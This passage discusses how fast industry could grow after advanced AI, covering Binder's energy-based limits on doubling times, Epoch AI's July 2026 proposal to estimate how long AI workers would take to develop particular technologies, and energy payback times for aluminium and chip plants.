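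Even if all these assumptions hold, the result is only the limit that energy places on growth. Binder says that vehicles, robots and chips have longer supply chains and might limit growth more. Someone would also have to build the first factories, so the figure of weeks in this calculation is compatible with an estimate of four years for the first doubling of today's electricity supply. A reader who reposted Moorhouse's *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), an interview with Binder, thought Binder's work showed that an industrial explosion was possible but revealed "very little about its likelihood".

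In *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (July 2026), Epoch AI argues that few people have tried to work out how hard particular technologies would be to develop. Forecasters often predict that superhuman AI would soon bring molecular machines or collectors around the Sun, but they mostly argue about how capable the AI would be. Epoch AI proposes choosing one technology, specifying the number, speed and abilities of the AI workers, and estimating how long they would take to develop it. It could think of only one public example, Binder's solar system.

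Such estimates can be right long before anyone builds the technology. In 1903, 41 years before a rocket reached space, Konstantin Tsiolkovsky calculated that liquid fuel could carry one there. Epoch AI admits that it chose successful examples and that the failures might look much worse.

Chip factories would be worth studying next, since electricity is only a small part of the cost of computation. In Binder's figures for today's economy, an aluminium plant takes 38 days to process as much energy as went into its buildings and machines. A semiconductor plant takes 235 days, not counting the time needed to get its machines working reliably.
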